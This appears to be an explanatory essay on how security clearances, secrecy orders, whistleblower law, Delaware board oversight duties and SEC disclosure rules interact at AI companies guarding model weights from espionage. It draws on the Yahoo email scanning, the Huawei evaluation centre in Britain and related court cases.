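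The two overlap when the order itself is classified, as many surveillance orders are. Even if the company wants to tell its chief executive and the court's order allows it, the agency can still object that she has no clearance. That may be why some of the employees who handled FISA requests had clearances.

In the early years, phone companies often cooperated without a court order. According to the inspector general's draft, the NSA sent companies letters asking for help, and they could refuse. Cleared employees kept quiet because the program was classified. After the Times revealed the program in December 2005, one company told the NSA that it would prefer a court order compelling it to hand over call records, presumably for legal protection. The surveillance court later issued the order.

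Klein had no clearance, and nobody had served him with an order, so neither kind of secrecy clearly applied to him. But AT&T could still have sued him, and the laws against leaking certain secrets apply even to people who have never held a clearance.

### Yahoo's email scanning

Yahoo's top executives kept a search of users' email secret from the company's security team. In 2015 Yahoo's lawyers received a classified directive to search all incoming mail for a specific string of characters, according to Reuters' *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions of Its Mail Users* (2016). Marissa Mayer, the chief executive, and Ron Bell, the general counsel, had the company comply. Mayer and other executives thought they would lose in court, perhaps partly because Yahoo had fought a FISA demand in 2007 and lost.

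They asked the company's email engineers to write a program that copied matching messages and stored them for remote retrieval, and did not involve the security team. The security team found the program in May, within weeks of its installation, and thought hackers had broken in. Alex Stamos, the head of security, resigned when he learned that Mayer had approved it. In June he announced that he had joined Facebook, but did not mention any trouble at Yahoo.

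Stamos told his staff that he had been left out of a decision that hurt users' security, and that a programming flaw could have let hackers read the stored messages, according to Reuters' sources. No evidence has emerged that anyone did, but the risk was serious because state-sponsored hackers had broken into 500 million Yahoo accounts in 2014, a breach the company disclosed in 2016. A security review before installation might well have caught the flaw.

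It isn't clear why the executives left the security team out. Perhaps the government wanted as few people as possible to know, or the executives expected Stamos to object. The email engineers knew enough to build the program, so the directive must have allowed Yahoo to tell at least some of the people whose work it needed. Yahoo could have argued that it needed its security staff to install the program safely. If the executives themselves chose to exclude the team, the secrecy rules explain only part of what went wrong.

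Reuters first attributed the story to two former employees and a third person. A later version, *Yahoo Secretly Scanned Customer Emails for U.S. Intelligence* (Menn, 2016), cited three former employees and a fourth person. IAPP's *Yahoo allegedly scanned emails for US intel but questions remain* noted that people were questioning the report's accuracy and that it was unclear which agency had made the demand. A day after the Reuters report, the Times reported that the demand came from a surveillance court judge and that Yahoo had adapted an existing filter for spam and child abuse images, which would be a smaller change than the custom program Reuters described. Stamos declined to be interviewed, so the account of his resignation comes from other people.

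Yahoo first responded on 4 October 2016 by saying that it was a law-abiding company and complied with US law. *What to Make of Yahoo's Email-Scanning Allegations* (Hackett, 2016) called this response cagey. The next day, according to WBUR's *Yahoo Scanned All Users' Incoming Emails For U.S. Government* (2016), Yahoo called the article about the scanning "misleading". It added that the scanning described in the article did not exist on its systems. Yahoo worded this denial in the present tense, so it didn't rule out such scanning in 2015. Two weeks later, Bell asked the Director of National Intelligence to declassify any such order so that the company could explain itself.

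*Yahoo scanned users' email for U.S. intelligence agencies* (2016), an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, criticized Yahoo for leaving the program out of its transparency report. Under the 2014 agreement, Yahoo could hardly have described it there. Companies publish order totals in bands of 1,000, and an order to search everyone's mail might add only one to the total, so readers could not tell it from an order about a single account.

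Yahoo's security staff did their job well when they found an unfamiliar program copying customers' mail soon after it appeared and treated it as an attack. If they had deleted it before asking anyone, they could have put the company in breach of a secret order. Once they learned that the chief executive had approved it, they had reason to wonder whether she had also approved the next suspicious program they found.

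An AI company could make the same mistake while trying to catch a spy. Suppose an agency suspects an engineer, asks two executives to let it install monitoring software on a training cluster, and tells them to keep it from everyone else. Good security staff would probably find the software, and their investigation could alert the engineer. If an executive told them to leave it alone and refused to say why, they might reasonably suspect the executive. They might also be slower to report the next unexplained program, even one that was copying the model weights.

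## Whom do cleared employees answer to?

The head of security in the invented scene answers to two authorities. The company pays him and can dismiss him, while the government granted his clearance and can withdraw it, in which case he would probably lose his job too. This usually causes no trouble because neither wants a foreign intelligence service to copy the model weights. Trouble starts when he learns something about his employer that the government expects him to report.

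### What he must report to the government

At a company with a facility clearance, cleared employees report to the facility security officer, who reports to the government. *Reporting requirements* (eCFR, Title 32, section 117.8) sets out the duties in full. The broadest is to report "adverse information", defined there as anything that reflects badly on a cleared employee's integrity or character, or suggests that the person can't protect secrets or might be an insider threat. Gambling debts or a lie on an expense claim could count. Companies may not report rumor or innuendo, but the section sets no standard of proof and makes no exception for executives. The duty remains even after the person leaves the company.

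Companies must also report attempts to get information out of cleared staff. When someone gives up a clearance, the company must report the reason. If an employee mishandles a secret and it gets out, the company's final report includes the employee's name, Social Security number and any punishment.

The duty to report adverse information covers only cleared employees. A company must therefore report a cleared junior analyst's debts but not an uncleared CEO's, although the CEO could do far more damage. A separate duty partly fills this gap. The company must promptly write to the nearest FBI field office about "actual, probable, or possible espionage" at any of its locations, whether or not the suspect has a clearance. That seems to cover both the engineer in the invented scene and an uncleared CEO.

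Employees can't successfully sue the company for defamation over reports it has to make, under a 1967 appeals court decision, *Becker v. Philco*. If they could, few companies would report a senior person without proof. But this protection leaves an innocent employee with little remedy against a false report. She may never learn who the source was, because the government can withhold the name of a source it promised confidentiality.

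Investigators can also come to the company. eCFR's *Procedures* requires the company to arrange private interviews with employees during working hours and to hand over personnel and security files on request.

### How the government can withdraw a clearance

The leading case on clearances concerns Thomas Egan, who started work in 1981 as a laborer at the Navy's Trident submarine refit facility in Bremerton, Washington. Two years later the Navy refused him a clearance because of convictions for assault and illegal gun possession, two earlier gun convictions that he had not disclosed, and his own statements about past drinking. Every job at the base required a clearance, so the Navy dismissed him. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints. One of its officials ruled that the Navy had not justified its refusal. The full board overruled her,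 an appeals court disagreed with the board, and the case went to the Supreme Court.

In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled five to three that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not judge whether the Navy was justified in refusing Egan a security clearance. The board could check whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had refused one, and whether Egan could have moved to a less sensitive post. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote in the Court's opinion that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance". He regarded a clearance decision as a prediction about someone's future behavior, best left to experts, and thought that officials should err on the side of refusal.

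Under this reasoning, people who have done nothing wrong can lose their jobs. Officials may refuse someone a clearance because they have close relatives in a hostile country, even though Blackmun accepted that a refusal does not imply disloyalty.

Fisher (2009) argues in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a paper for the Law Library of Congress, that *Egan* was originally about what Congress meant in a statute and that the Court strayed into presidential powers. Officials have since cited the case to claim much broader authority. Goldberg writes in *Security-Clearance Decisions and Constitutional Rights* that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has never considered a challenge to the merits of an individual clearance decision. Several of its judges have shown interest in reconsidering the doctrine, or at least clarifying how it applies to constitutional claims.

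Egan worked for the government, so he could appeal his dismissal to a board, but a company's employee has no such board. He can get a hearing about the clearance itself, though often late. According to *When Continuous Vetting Flags Your Cleared Employee*, a post on a recruitment site for cleared workers, a suspension is only interim, and a case reaches a hearing only after a final adverse decision. The company can act before then, and it has good reason to replace a head of security who can't enter the classified briefing room for eight months.

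A cleared employee who is fired loses one job, but losing his clearance could end his career in cleared work. He will therefore probably side with the government in a close case. He may side with the AI company instead if it pays him in shares worth more than he could earn in decades of government service.

### When the report concerns the CEO

Suppose the CEO in the invented scene later gets a clearance and becomes her company's senior management official. Her facility security officer, whom she appointed, notices from her expenses that she has had dinner three times in Geneva with an adviser to a foreign government. Her assistant, who was there, says the adviser asked which engineers had developed a particular training method and offered to invest in a fund that her brother runs. She has reported none of this.

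The officer has receipts and a first-hand account, so this is more than rumor. The adviser may have been trying to get information out of her, and her silence reflects badly on her, so the officer has at least two reasons to report it. If the adviser also wanted a controlling stake in the company, the company would have to disclose those talks too.

Section 117.8 doesn't require him to get her approval. He could ask her to explain first, which would often be fair, since she may have just forgotten to report the dinners. But if he suspects espionage, asking would warn her, and the FBI would probably prefer that he didn't.

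The agency that receives his report may do nothing, ask her about the dinners or suspend her clearance. A suspension would leave the company without a cleared official it must have, and could put its facility clearance and classified contracts at risk. The company's general counsel may therefore urge the officer to wait until he knows more. Waiting a day or two is reasonable, but if the officer waits a month he has probably broken the rule.

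The CEO can't lawfully stop the report, but she can dismiss the officer and appoint someone more obliging. This would be hard to hide, because the company must tell the government when it replaces one of its key officials and when a cleared employee leaves. An agency that hears about the CEO's dinners and, days later, about her security officer's departure will probably connect the two. Keeping him but cutting his budget would be safer for her, although she would still have to certify in writing each year that management fully supports the security program.

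Some SpaceX employees who complained about Elon Musk's security reporting lost their jobs, according to The New York Times. A security officer who has read that story may reasonably conclude that reporting the CEO is riskier for him than staying silent, since perhaps nobody will ever find out if he does.

### Where else he can complain

An employee whose security officer won't act can use a federal hotline. Federal agencies run hotlines on which contractor staff can report security problems "without fear of reprisal", and companies must tell all their personnel about them. The government also encourages staff to use the company's own channels, according to the eCFR. That makes sense for reporting a lost laptop, but it is poor advice when the report concerns the CEO.

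The main protection against reprisals for employees of Defense Department contractors is section 4701 of Title 10 of the US Code. It forbids companies from dismissing or demoting an employee for reporting a violation of law related to a contract, gross waste, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Employees may take these reports to a member of Congress, an inspector general, the Justice Department or a manager whose job is to investigate misconduct, among others. If the company retaliates, the department can order it to reinstate the employee with back pay, and an employee who gets no relief can sue.

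The section excludes contractors' employees whose disclosures concern an intelligence agency's activities or something they discovered while working for one. A different law, section 3234 of Title 50, has protected those employees since 2018, but it leaves enforcement to the executive branch. Much of what a cleared team at an AI company learns would presumably come from intelligence agencies, so the team may have only this weaker protection.

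Neither law gives anyone a right to share classified information with people the government has not authorized. The head of security can take classified evidence to a cleared investigator, but not to a reporter, an uncleared lawyer, or uncleared directors, even though the directors may be the only people who can remove the CEO.

Sometimes the government is at fault, as an agent might be who pressures a cleared employee to search an engineer's private messages without legal authority. A 1998 law lets employees of an intelligence agency's contractors report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible before it moves toward the congressional intelligence committees. President Obama's 2009 order forbids officials to classify information to conceal a crime or prevent embarrassment, and it lets a cleared person challenge a classification that seems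 improper. Congress has also forbidden officials to withdraw someone's clearance as punishment for a lawful disclosure. But the employee's appeal stays largely within the executive branch, so he still depends on the government to correct itself.

State law adds little on classified matters. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, protects employees at AI developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents as part of their job. They may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. A head of security who guards the model weights could well qualify for this protection.

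But a state can't authorize anyone to release federal secrets, and the attorney general's staff would normally lack both the clearance and the need-to-know. The act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

The head of security could still report the unclassified part of the problem. He could tell the attorney general that the company had rejected three requests to limit access to the weights, as long as he did not reveal what prompted the requests. He could take the classified part to a cleared FBI agent. The act would arguably protect him for that report too, since the FBI is a federal authority.

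### Security officers at foreign-owned phone companies

Foreign-owned American phone and internet carriers have had employees in this position for decades. When a foreign company wants to buy a carrier, federal agencies often insist on a security agreement before regulators approve the sale. These agreements commonly require the carrier to appoint a security officer whom the government must accept and who reports incidents to it.

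One of the best-known agreements dates from 2003, when a company owned by the Singaporean state was buying Global Crossing, which ran undersea cables. Craig Timberg and Ellen Nakashima of The Washington Post described its terms in 2013. Half of the directors had to be US citizens with clearances. They oversaw the general counsel and the heads of network operations, security and personnel, all of whom also had to be cleared citizens. The FBI and the departments of Defense, Justice and Homeland Security could object to any of these appointments. Under such agreements, vetted citizens handled the government's surveillance requests and in many cases could not tell the company's own executives and directors about them.

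When the government can veto the appointment of a security officer, the carrier has a harder time replacing him with someone more obliging. But the carrier still pays him, and its executives decide how seriously to take his warnings, although fines give them a reason to listen.

T-Mobile, whose main owner is Germany's Deutsche Telekom, signed a security agreement in 2018 to win approval for its merger with Sprint. In August 2024 the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies led by the Treasury, announced that T-Mobile had paid a $60 million penalty for breaking the agreement. According to the committee, T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data between August 2020 and June 2021, and did not report some of the incidents promptly. The company blamed technical problems during the merger. It said the data concerned a small number of law enforcement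 requests and had never left the law enforcement community.

The committee penalized T-Mobile partly for reporting late, so a security officer can now cite that penalty when executives want to delay reporting. But the penalty was small, at less than 0.1 percent of the company's 2023 revenue.

### The Huawei centre in Britain

The fullest public test of divided loyalty was at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecom equipment, had become a major supplier to British phone networks, and in 2010 it agreed with the British government to open the centre. Huawei owned the centre and paid its staff, who numbered about 40 by 2019, to find faults in the company's products.

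The centre's staff needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of Britain's intelligence services hold. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, sponsored their vetting. NCSC described the centre as belonging to Huawei's British company but "directed by NCSC". Four people who started there in 2017 and 2018 failed the vetting and had to leave, so the British government could in effect remove Huawei's employees.

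In 2013, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee criticized the arrangement as too lax, Mobile News reports. It objected mainly that Huawei was policing itself, and wanted GCHQ employees to do the work. The government's National Security Adviser then reviewed the centre and left the staff on Huawei's payroll, which probably made it easier for them to get Huawei's closely guarded source code, the human-readable instructions behind its software. But GCHQ took the lead in choosing the centre's senior managers, and an oversight board began work in 2014.

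The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) sets out the board's terms. The head of the NCSC chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. Civil servants, network operators and other Huawei managers also had seats. Members were to work by consensus, but GCHQ made the final decision if they disagreed.

From 2012, the centre sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected network operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. If a flaw was of national significance, however, the centre could delay giving Huawei the full details while the British networks protected themselves. This happened in 2019, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). For some time, therefore, staff paid by Huawei knew about a serious flaw in its product and withheld the full details from the company.

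### What the auditors and the engineers found

Each year the board had the accounting firm Ernst & Young check whether the centre was operating independently of Huawei's headquarters. The auditors held the same high clearance as the centre's staff, and under the board's terms the British government paid for their work. The audits' findings about the centre's independence were much more favourable than the centre's findings about Huawei's products.

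| Year examined | Auditors' findings on independence | Findings on Huawei's products |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | No major concerns, but the centre had no record that the NCSC had approved its plan of work | Huawei could not reliably rebuild its products from their source code |
| 2018 | No major concerns, but Huawei delivered some equipment and information late | Several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues; no material progress on earlier problems |
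| 2019 | Huawei received three reports before the NCSC and the operators did, all about low-impact flaws | Critical flaws in fixed-line equipment; limited progress |
| 2020 | Huawei was late in renewing the centre's authority to run itself | Repairs on schedule, but no overall improvement in quality |

The centre's analysts read source code, but the networks run software that Huawei builds from it. Unless the analysts can build the same software from the code they have read, they can't be sure they have checked the right code. Huawei's headquarters had also sent the centre only part of the code for its products. When it sent the code again in 2017, every package contained more than before. Even analysts who were completely loyal to Britain could miss a flaw because Huawei controlled what they saw.

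In the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), the NCSC found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering but did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the board regarded this as only an initial budget for activities that Huawei had not yet specified.

In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in Huawei's fixed-line equipment, and British operators had to take extraordinary measures to limit the risk. Huawei fixed the flaws but introduced another major one in the process. From 2018 to 2020, the board told the government that it could give only limited assurance about the risks from Huawei's equipment.

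Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* cited the discovery of these problems as evidence that the arrangement was working. The NCSC had drawn the same conclusion. The centre had done its job, which was to find and report faults, but the operators still had the faulty equipment, and the board had no formal role in Huawei's plan to improve its engineering.

### What became of the centre

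American sanctions reduced the centre's role more than any doubt about its staff's loyalty did. In May 2019 the US government put Huawei on a trade blacklist, which soon covered the centre too because it was part of Huawei's British company. The listing made some testing equipment harder to get. In November 2020 the centre moved to a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which Huawei still owned indirectly but which was not on the blacklist.

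After the United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei in May 2020, the NCSC worried that it and the centre could no longer give enough assurance about some of the company's products. In July the British government decided to remove Huawei's equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. A legal order followed in October 2022. A minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Huawei* (2024) gives the remaining deadlines as the end of 2025 and the end of 2027.

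The oversight board has since closed. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the responsible department had replaced it with "stronger departmental governance arrangements". Companies House's *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited* shows that the centre's company was still filing documents in December 2023, and CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited* lists it as active in 2026. How much testing its staff still do is unclear.

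### What the centre's independence depended on

The centre's staff reported hundreds of flaws in their employer's products to its customers and to a foreign government. They could do this largely because Huawei had given up powers that an employer normally keeps. GCHQ took the lead in choosing senior managers, so an ambitious analyst had little to gain from pleasing headquarters. The centre's managing director could hire people and spend the agreed budget without asking headquarters. Customers usually received the findings at the same time as Huawei, so the company had little chance to soften them first.

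Huawei presumably accepted all this because it wanted to keep selling equipment in Britain. An AI company that does little government work would have much less reason to give up so much control over its security staff.

Some of these powers were fragile. The managing director's authority came from a letter that Huawei had to renew. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), the letter expired on 20 December 2020 and Huawei was late in replacing it, so for a time the managing director ran the centre without written authority. The board still concluded that the centre had stayed independent throughout the year. It also considered it vital that the NCSC be free to choose which products the centre examined, but a contractual matter limited that freedom in the same year.

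The centre did not always follow its rule about simultaneous reports either. In 2019, seven years after the practice began, three reports reached Huawei first. The centre then changed its software so that nobody could create a report for Huawei before one existed for the NCSC or the operators, which is probably more reliable than asking people to remember the rule.

The good audit results are weaker evidence of the staff's independence from Huawei than they seem. The board told the auditors, Ernst & Young, not to judge the quality of the technical testing, access to the centre's computer systems or whether the overall arrangement was sensible. The auditors could find out whether headquarters had blocked a purchase, but not whether an analyst had toned down a finding. The staff's findings are better evidence, because staff who wanted to please Huawei would probably not have produced them.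 The NCSC also reviewed the staff's technical work each year and considered it world-class.

But the staff had strong reasons to please GCHQ, which led the selection of their managers and, through its cyber security arm, sponsored their clearances. They were independent of Huawei but not of the British government. An intelligence agency that learns of a flaw before the manufacturer does might be tempted to keep it secret and use it to spy in other countries. Nothing public suggests that GCHQ did so, and the board said the delay in 2019 was meant to protect British networks. Still, Huawei had to trust the agency on this, much as the CEO in the invented scene has to trust the FBI.

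The flaws that the centre made public resulted from poor engineering. As far as is known, its staff never had to report that their employer had deliberately built in a way for China to spy on Britain. That would have been a harder test of their loyalty, especially for anyone with friends or family at Huawei.

Huawei's representatives on the board agreed to every report from 2018 to 2021, including those most critical of its engineering. No reports appeared after 2021, although work at the centre continued. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cites a Telegraph report that Nadine Dorries, then a British government minister, decided to withhold publication.

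## Can directors oversee a risk they may not be told about?

Huawei's executives sat on the board that oversaw the Banbury centre, so they usually learned about the flaws it found. The directors of an AI company may hear nothing about a spy among its engineers, even though shareholders can sue them for failing to oversee the company. If the spy succeeds, a court may have to decide whether the directors neglected their duty when federal law had prevented them from performing it.

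### What Delaware law asks of directors

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs their directors' duties even if their offices are elsewhere. Shareholders usually enforce those duties through a derivative suit, in which they sue the directors on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company.

The duty of oversight is also called the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a health care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The judge approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but he wrote that a board must make sure the company has a reporting system good enough that "appropriate information will come to its attention in a timely manner", as quoted in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Director’s Duty of Oversight after Marchand in “Caremark” Case* (2022).

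In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this standard and treated a breach as disloyalty, which requires bad faith. Shareholders' claims are therefore hard to prove, because carelessness is not enough. They are also dangerous for directors, because Delaware lets a company protect its directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

*2024 Caremark Developments*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes two ways shareholders can show that directors acted in bad faith. They can show that the directors "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system for the company's key compliance risks, or that the directors had one and consciously ignored it, "disabling themselves from being informed" of problems.

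Claims of the first kind rarely succeeded until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). The ice cream maker Blue Bell had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because the plaintiff alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the court's minimum requirement that a board "make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to put reasonable monitoring in place.

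Blue Bell's managers reported to the board on operations in general and decided whether to mention food safety. The court held that this was not enough for something "essential and mission critical", JD Supra reports. An AI company's board has a similar gap in its information if it learns about spies only when an agency allows it to, although the company's managers didn't create that gap.

Shareholders have since sued under this duty far more often. According to *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025), an oversight suit now follows nearly every corporate fiasco, yet the doctrine remains one of the least clearly spelled out in corporate law. Any prediction about how it applies to classified warnings is therefore partly a guess.

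### Is the theft of a model that kind of risk?

It is easy to argue for treating it this way, because a company that trains leading AI models depends on its weights at least as much as Blue Bell depended on clean factories, and a thief who stole them could endanger people outside the company. *Board Oversight of Privacy and Cybersecurity Risk* (2019), which the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth wrote a few months after *Marchand*, says the decision has implications for cybersecurity too.

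But the courts have mostly applied the duty when companies broke the law, and a company robbed by a foreign state is the victim of a crime. That difference helped the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers used to break into government agencies in 2020. Shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years before the attack came to light. In 2022 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, accepted that cybersecurity was critical to such a company, but it dismissed the suit because the shareholders had not shown that the directors had let the company violate the law or had otherwise acted in bad faith. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the dismissal the next year.

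An AI company is in a somewhat weaker position than SolarWinds was, because some of its security promises now have legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased model weights. A board that never checked whether the company was following its framework could be ignoring a legal obligation as well as a business risk.

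So a court might well treat the security of model weights as something the board must monitor. It would be less likely to hold directors liable for a single theft by a skilled foreign intelligence service.

### What the head of security owes the board

Directors depend on managers for most of what they know. In *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), the Delaware Court of Chancery concluded from this that officers have a duty of oversight too. Shareholders had sued the former head of human resources at McDonald's over sexual harassment at the company. According to Latham & Watkins' *Delaware Chancery Court Extends Oversight Duties to Non Director Corporate Officers*, officers must report upward credible information that the company may be breaking the law and raise warning signs within their own areas.

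An FBI agent's statement that a foreign intelligence service has recruited one of the company's engineers is one of the clearest warning signs a company can get, and it falls within the head of security's area of responsibility. If he is legally an officer, which depends on his powers and not just his title, he seems to have a duty to report it to the board, even though he could go to prison for doing so.

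The most likely resolution of this conflict comes from agency law, the general law on people who act for others. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of that law that judges often follow, requires an agent to tell the principal important facts only if he can do so "without violating a superior duty" to someone else. The nondisclosure agreement creates such a duty to the government, and criminal law reinforces it. On this view, the head of security doesn't wrong his employer by keeping the secret.

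Courts normally treat a company as knowing whatever its employees learn in their jobs, but the *Restatement* makes an exception for an employee who owes someone else a duty not to tell. So the company and its uncleared directors could argue that they legally never knew about the spy.

These rules protect him only for withholding the classified part. He can report that he asked for an engineer's access to be cut and that the CEO refused, if the agency has approved that wording. Secrecy law does not excuse him if he keeps quiet about the refusal to avoid a quarrel with the CEO.

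### How the directors could defend themselves

The directors' simplest defense is that **obeying the law is not bad faith**. Delaware courts consider directors disloyal if they knowingly have the company break the law, even when doing so is profitable. It would be odd for the same courts to punish directors for not persuading an employee to commit a federal offense by revealing classified information. A Delaware director normally has a right to see almost any company record relevant to the job, but that right comes from state law and yields to the federal rules on classified information.

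This is a good defense for a director who didn't receive a particular warning, but a poor one for a board that gets no reports on the security of its company's models, because most of what a board needs to ask about isn't classified. Directors can lawfully ask how many people can copy the weights, whether outside testers have managed to steal them, and how often the CEO has overruled the head of security.

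Directors may also say that they **relied on someone who was cleared**. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on information from officers, from a committee of the board or from experts chosen with reasonable care. A board can also give a committee many of its powers, so on a board of nine, two cleared directors could act on a warning that the other seven never hear.

The protection is hard to apply if the cleared person can't report anything, because the other directors then have no information to rely on. They are trusting the person instead, and they should at least have evidence that this trust is reasonable. The court in *Marchand* objected to managers choosing what to tell the board, since managers may hide their own failures. Secrecy is less suspicious when an agency insists on it, but the directors can't easily tell whether one has, because a head of security who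 had ignored a warning could also say that the matter was classified. The directors could ask the agency to confirm that it had imposed the restriction, though the agency need not answer.

The shareholders' best reply is that some boards chose not to know. If "disabling themselves from being informed" is evidence of directors' bad faith, an exclusion resolution looks like a written admission that they did so.

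That reply is probably too broad. Federal rules provide for these resolutions, and an AI company with no classified contract usually can't get its directors cleared through the contractor system, so its board has made no choice. The reply is stronger against a board that could have had several cleared directors, knew that foreign intelligence services wanted its models, and excluded everyone it could to avoid the paperwork.

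| What the board did | Shareholders' likely prospects |
|---|---|
| Set up no reporting on the security of the weights | Fair, if the court sees security as a legal obligation and not only a business risk |
| Set up good reporting, but an agency withheld the one crucial warning | Poor |
| Received an unclassified tear line about a likely theft and ignored it | Good, if the court sees security as a legal obligation |
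| Excluded most directors and never asked who was handling secret warnings in their place | Uncertain |

These estimates rest on general principles. No court seems to have ruled on whether directors can breach the duty of oversight by failing to learn something they may not lawfully hear, and none of the four leading cases involved classified information. There also seems to be no scholarship devoted to the question, though the literature on oversight is large and someone may have addressed it in passing.

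### Why such a suit would be hard to try

Shareholders usually demand the board's minutes before they sue. In *Marchand*, the minutes did not mention food safety, which was powerful evidence against the directors. According to an article on JD Supra, a court may infer a breach when a board received no reports on a critical subject. If a board scrupulously followed the secrecy rules, its minutes might look the same as those of a board that never considered espionage.

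The directors may not be able to correct this impression in a civil suit, because the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of court if revealing it would endanger national security. Suppose the cleared directors left an engineer under suspicion in his job for a month because the FBI wanted to watch him, and he then stole the model. Their decision would look reckless to anyone who didn't know about the FBI's request, and the government might stop them from mentioning it.

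Some federal courts dismiss a claim if the privilege prevents the defendant from presenting a valid defense. Dismissal would be fair to these directors, but it would leave the shareholders without an answer and also help directors who had behaved badly and happened to hold a secret. It is unclear how a Delaware judge would handle the problem.

### Whom the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic answer to

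OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors still have a duty of oversight, but they must also balance the shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of other people the company affects. Delaware's statute protects a director's balancing decision if, among other things, it is "informed and disinterested", so a director who lacks a crucial fact may have trouble claiming protection. A court could reasonably read "informed" to mean informed as far as the law allows, but that reading isn't explicit in the statute.

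Ordinary shareholders do not fully control either board. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of the directors. The trustees are supposed to judge whether the board is serving the company's mission. They are further removed from a classified warning than the directors are, and the government could treat their power over the board as influence that must be either cleared or excluded.

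A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled OpenAI's business since a reorganization in October 2025. The foundation appoints the directors of the business and has a Safety and Security Committee that can stop the release of a model. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general accepted, these directors may consider only the mission, not profit, when deciding safety and security questions, so they would struggle to argue that protecting the weights is a minor commercial matter.

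The foundation's role adds a difficulty because the parent of a cleared subsidiary must itself be cleared or excluded. If the government cleared OpenAI's business and the foundation chose exclusion, the committee responsible for security would not have access to the most serious security warnings. Its members could still get access as individuals. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, was a member when OpenAI reorganized, but it is not publicly known whether any member currently has such access.

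Delaware law doesn't apply to every AI developer. SpaceX, which owns xAI, reincorporated in Texas in 2024, but Alphabet, which owns Google, is still a Delaware corporation.

### What a company may leave out of its filings

Directors can do their work in private, but a company that sells shares to the public also has to tell investors about its important risks, in documents that foreign intelligence services can read.

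The federal securities rule *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy*, in the eCFR, bars any prospectus or other document connected with a securities offering from containing information that an agency has classified, even if other rules would require its disclosure. A matching rule in the Code of Federal Regulations covers listed companies' quarterly and annual reports.

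Before the company can leave material out of a report as secret, it must submit the material to the agency concerned, obtain the agency's written statement and give that statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to the copy at FindLaw. Somebody with a clearance has to handle this, so an uncleared chief financial officer may sign a report without knowing what her colleagues left out.

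Listed companies must keep accurate books and proper accounting controls, but a less well-known exemption in the Securities Exchange Act lifts that duty for people who cooperate with an agency on a matter of national security. They need a specific written directive from the agency's head, issued under the president's authority, which expires after a year unless the agency renews it. In May 2006 President Bush let the Director of National Intelligence issue such directives. Nobody outside the government knows how often they have been used.

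Neither exemption gives a company permission to mislead investors. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* that pure silence does not violate the main rule against securities fraud, but that a half-truth can. An AI company that says nothing about a theft therefore faces less risk of liability under that rule than one that says it knows of no serious breach.

Standard warnings to investors can also become half-truths. AI companies tell investors that foreign governments may try to steal their models. If one has already tried, the warning presents a past event as a possibility, and some courts have found such warnings misleading. The uncleared lawyers who wrote it would have acted in good faith. The head of security might notice the problem when reviewing the draft, but if he asked the lawyers to change the warning, they could guess why.

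### When the Attorney General can delay bad news

A separate rule that the SEC adopted in 2023 requires a listed company to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The SEC's definition covers any unauthorized occurrence on a company's computer systems that endangers the information there, so it would include an engineer copying the weights without permission as well as an outside attack.

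The Attorney General can postpone the announcement by telling the SEC in writing that it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a final delay of up to 60 days, but only for a risk to national security. To delay beyond those 120 days, the company needs a special order from the SEC.

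Companies normally make the request through the FBI, and they must do so quickly because the four days keep running while officials consider it. This process suits a company that discovers a theft itself and whose leaders know the facts. If the theft is known only through classified intelligence, the company should follow the older rule on classified information, which has no time limit.

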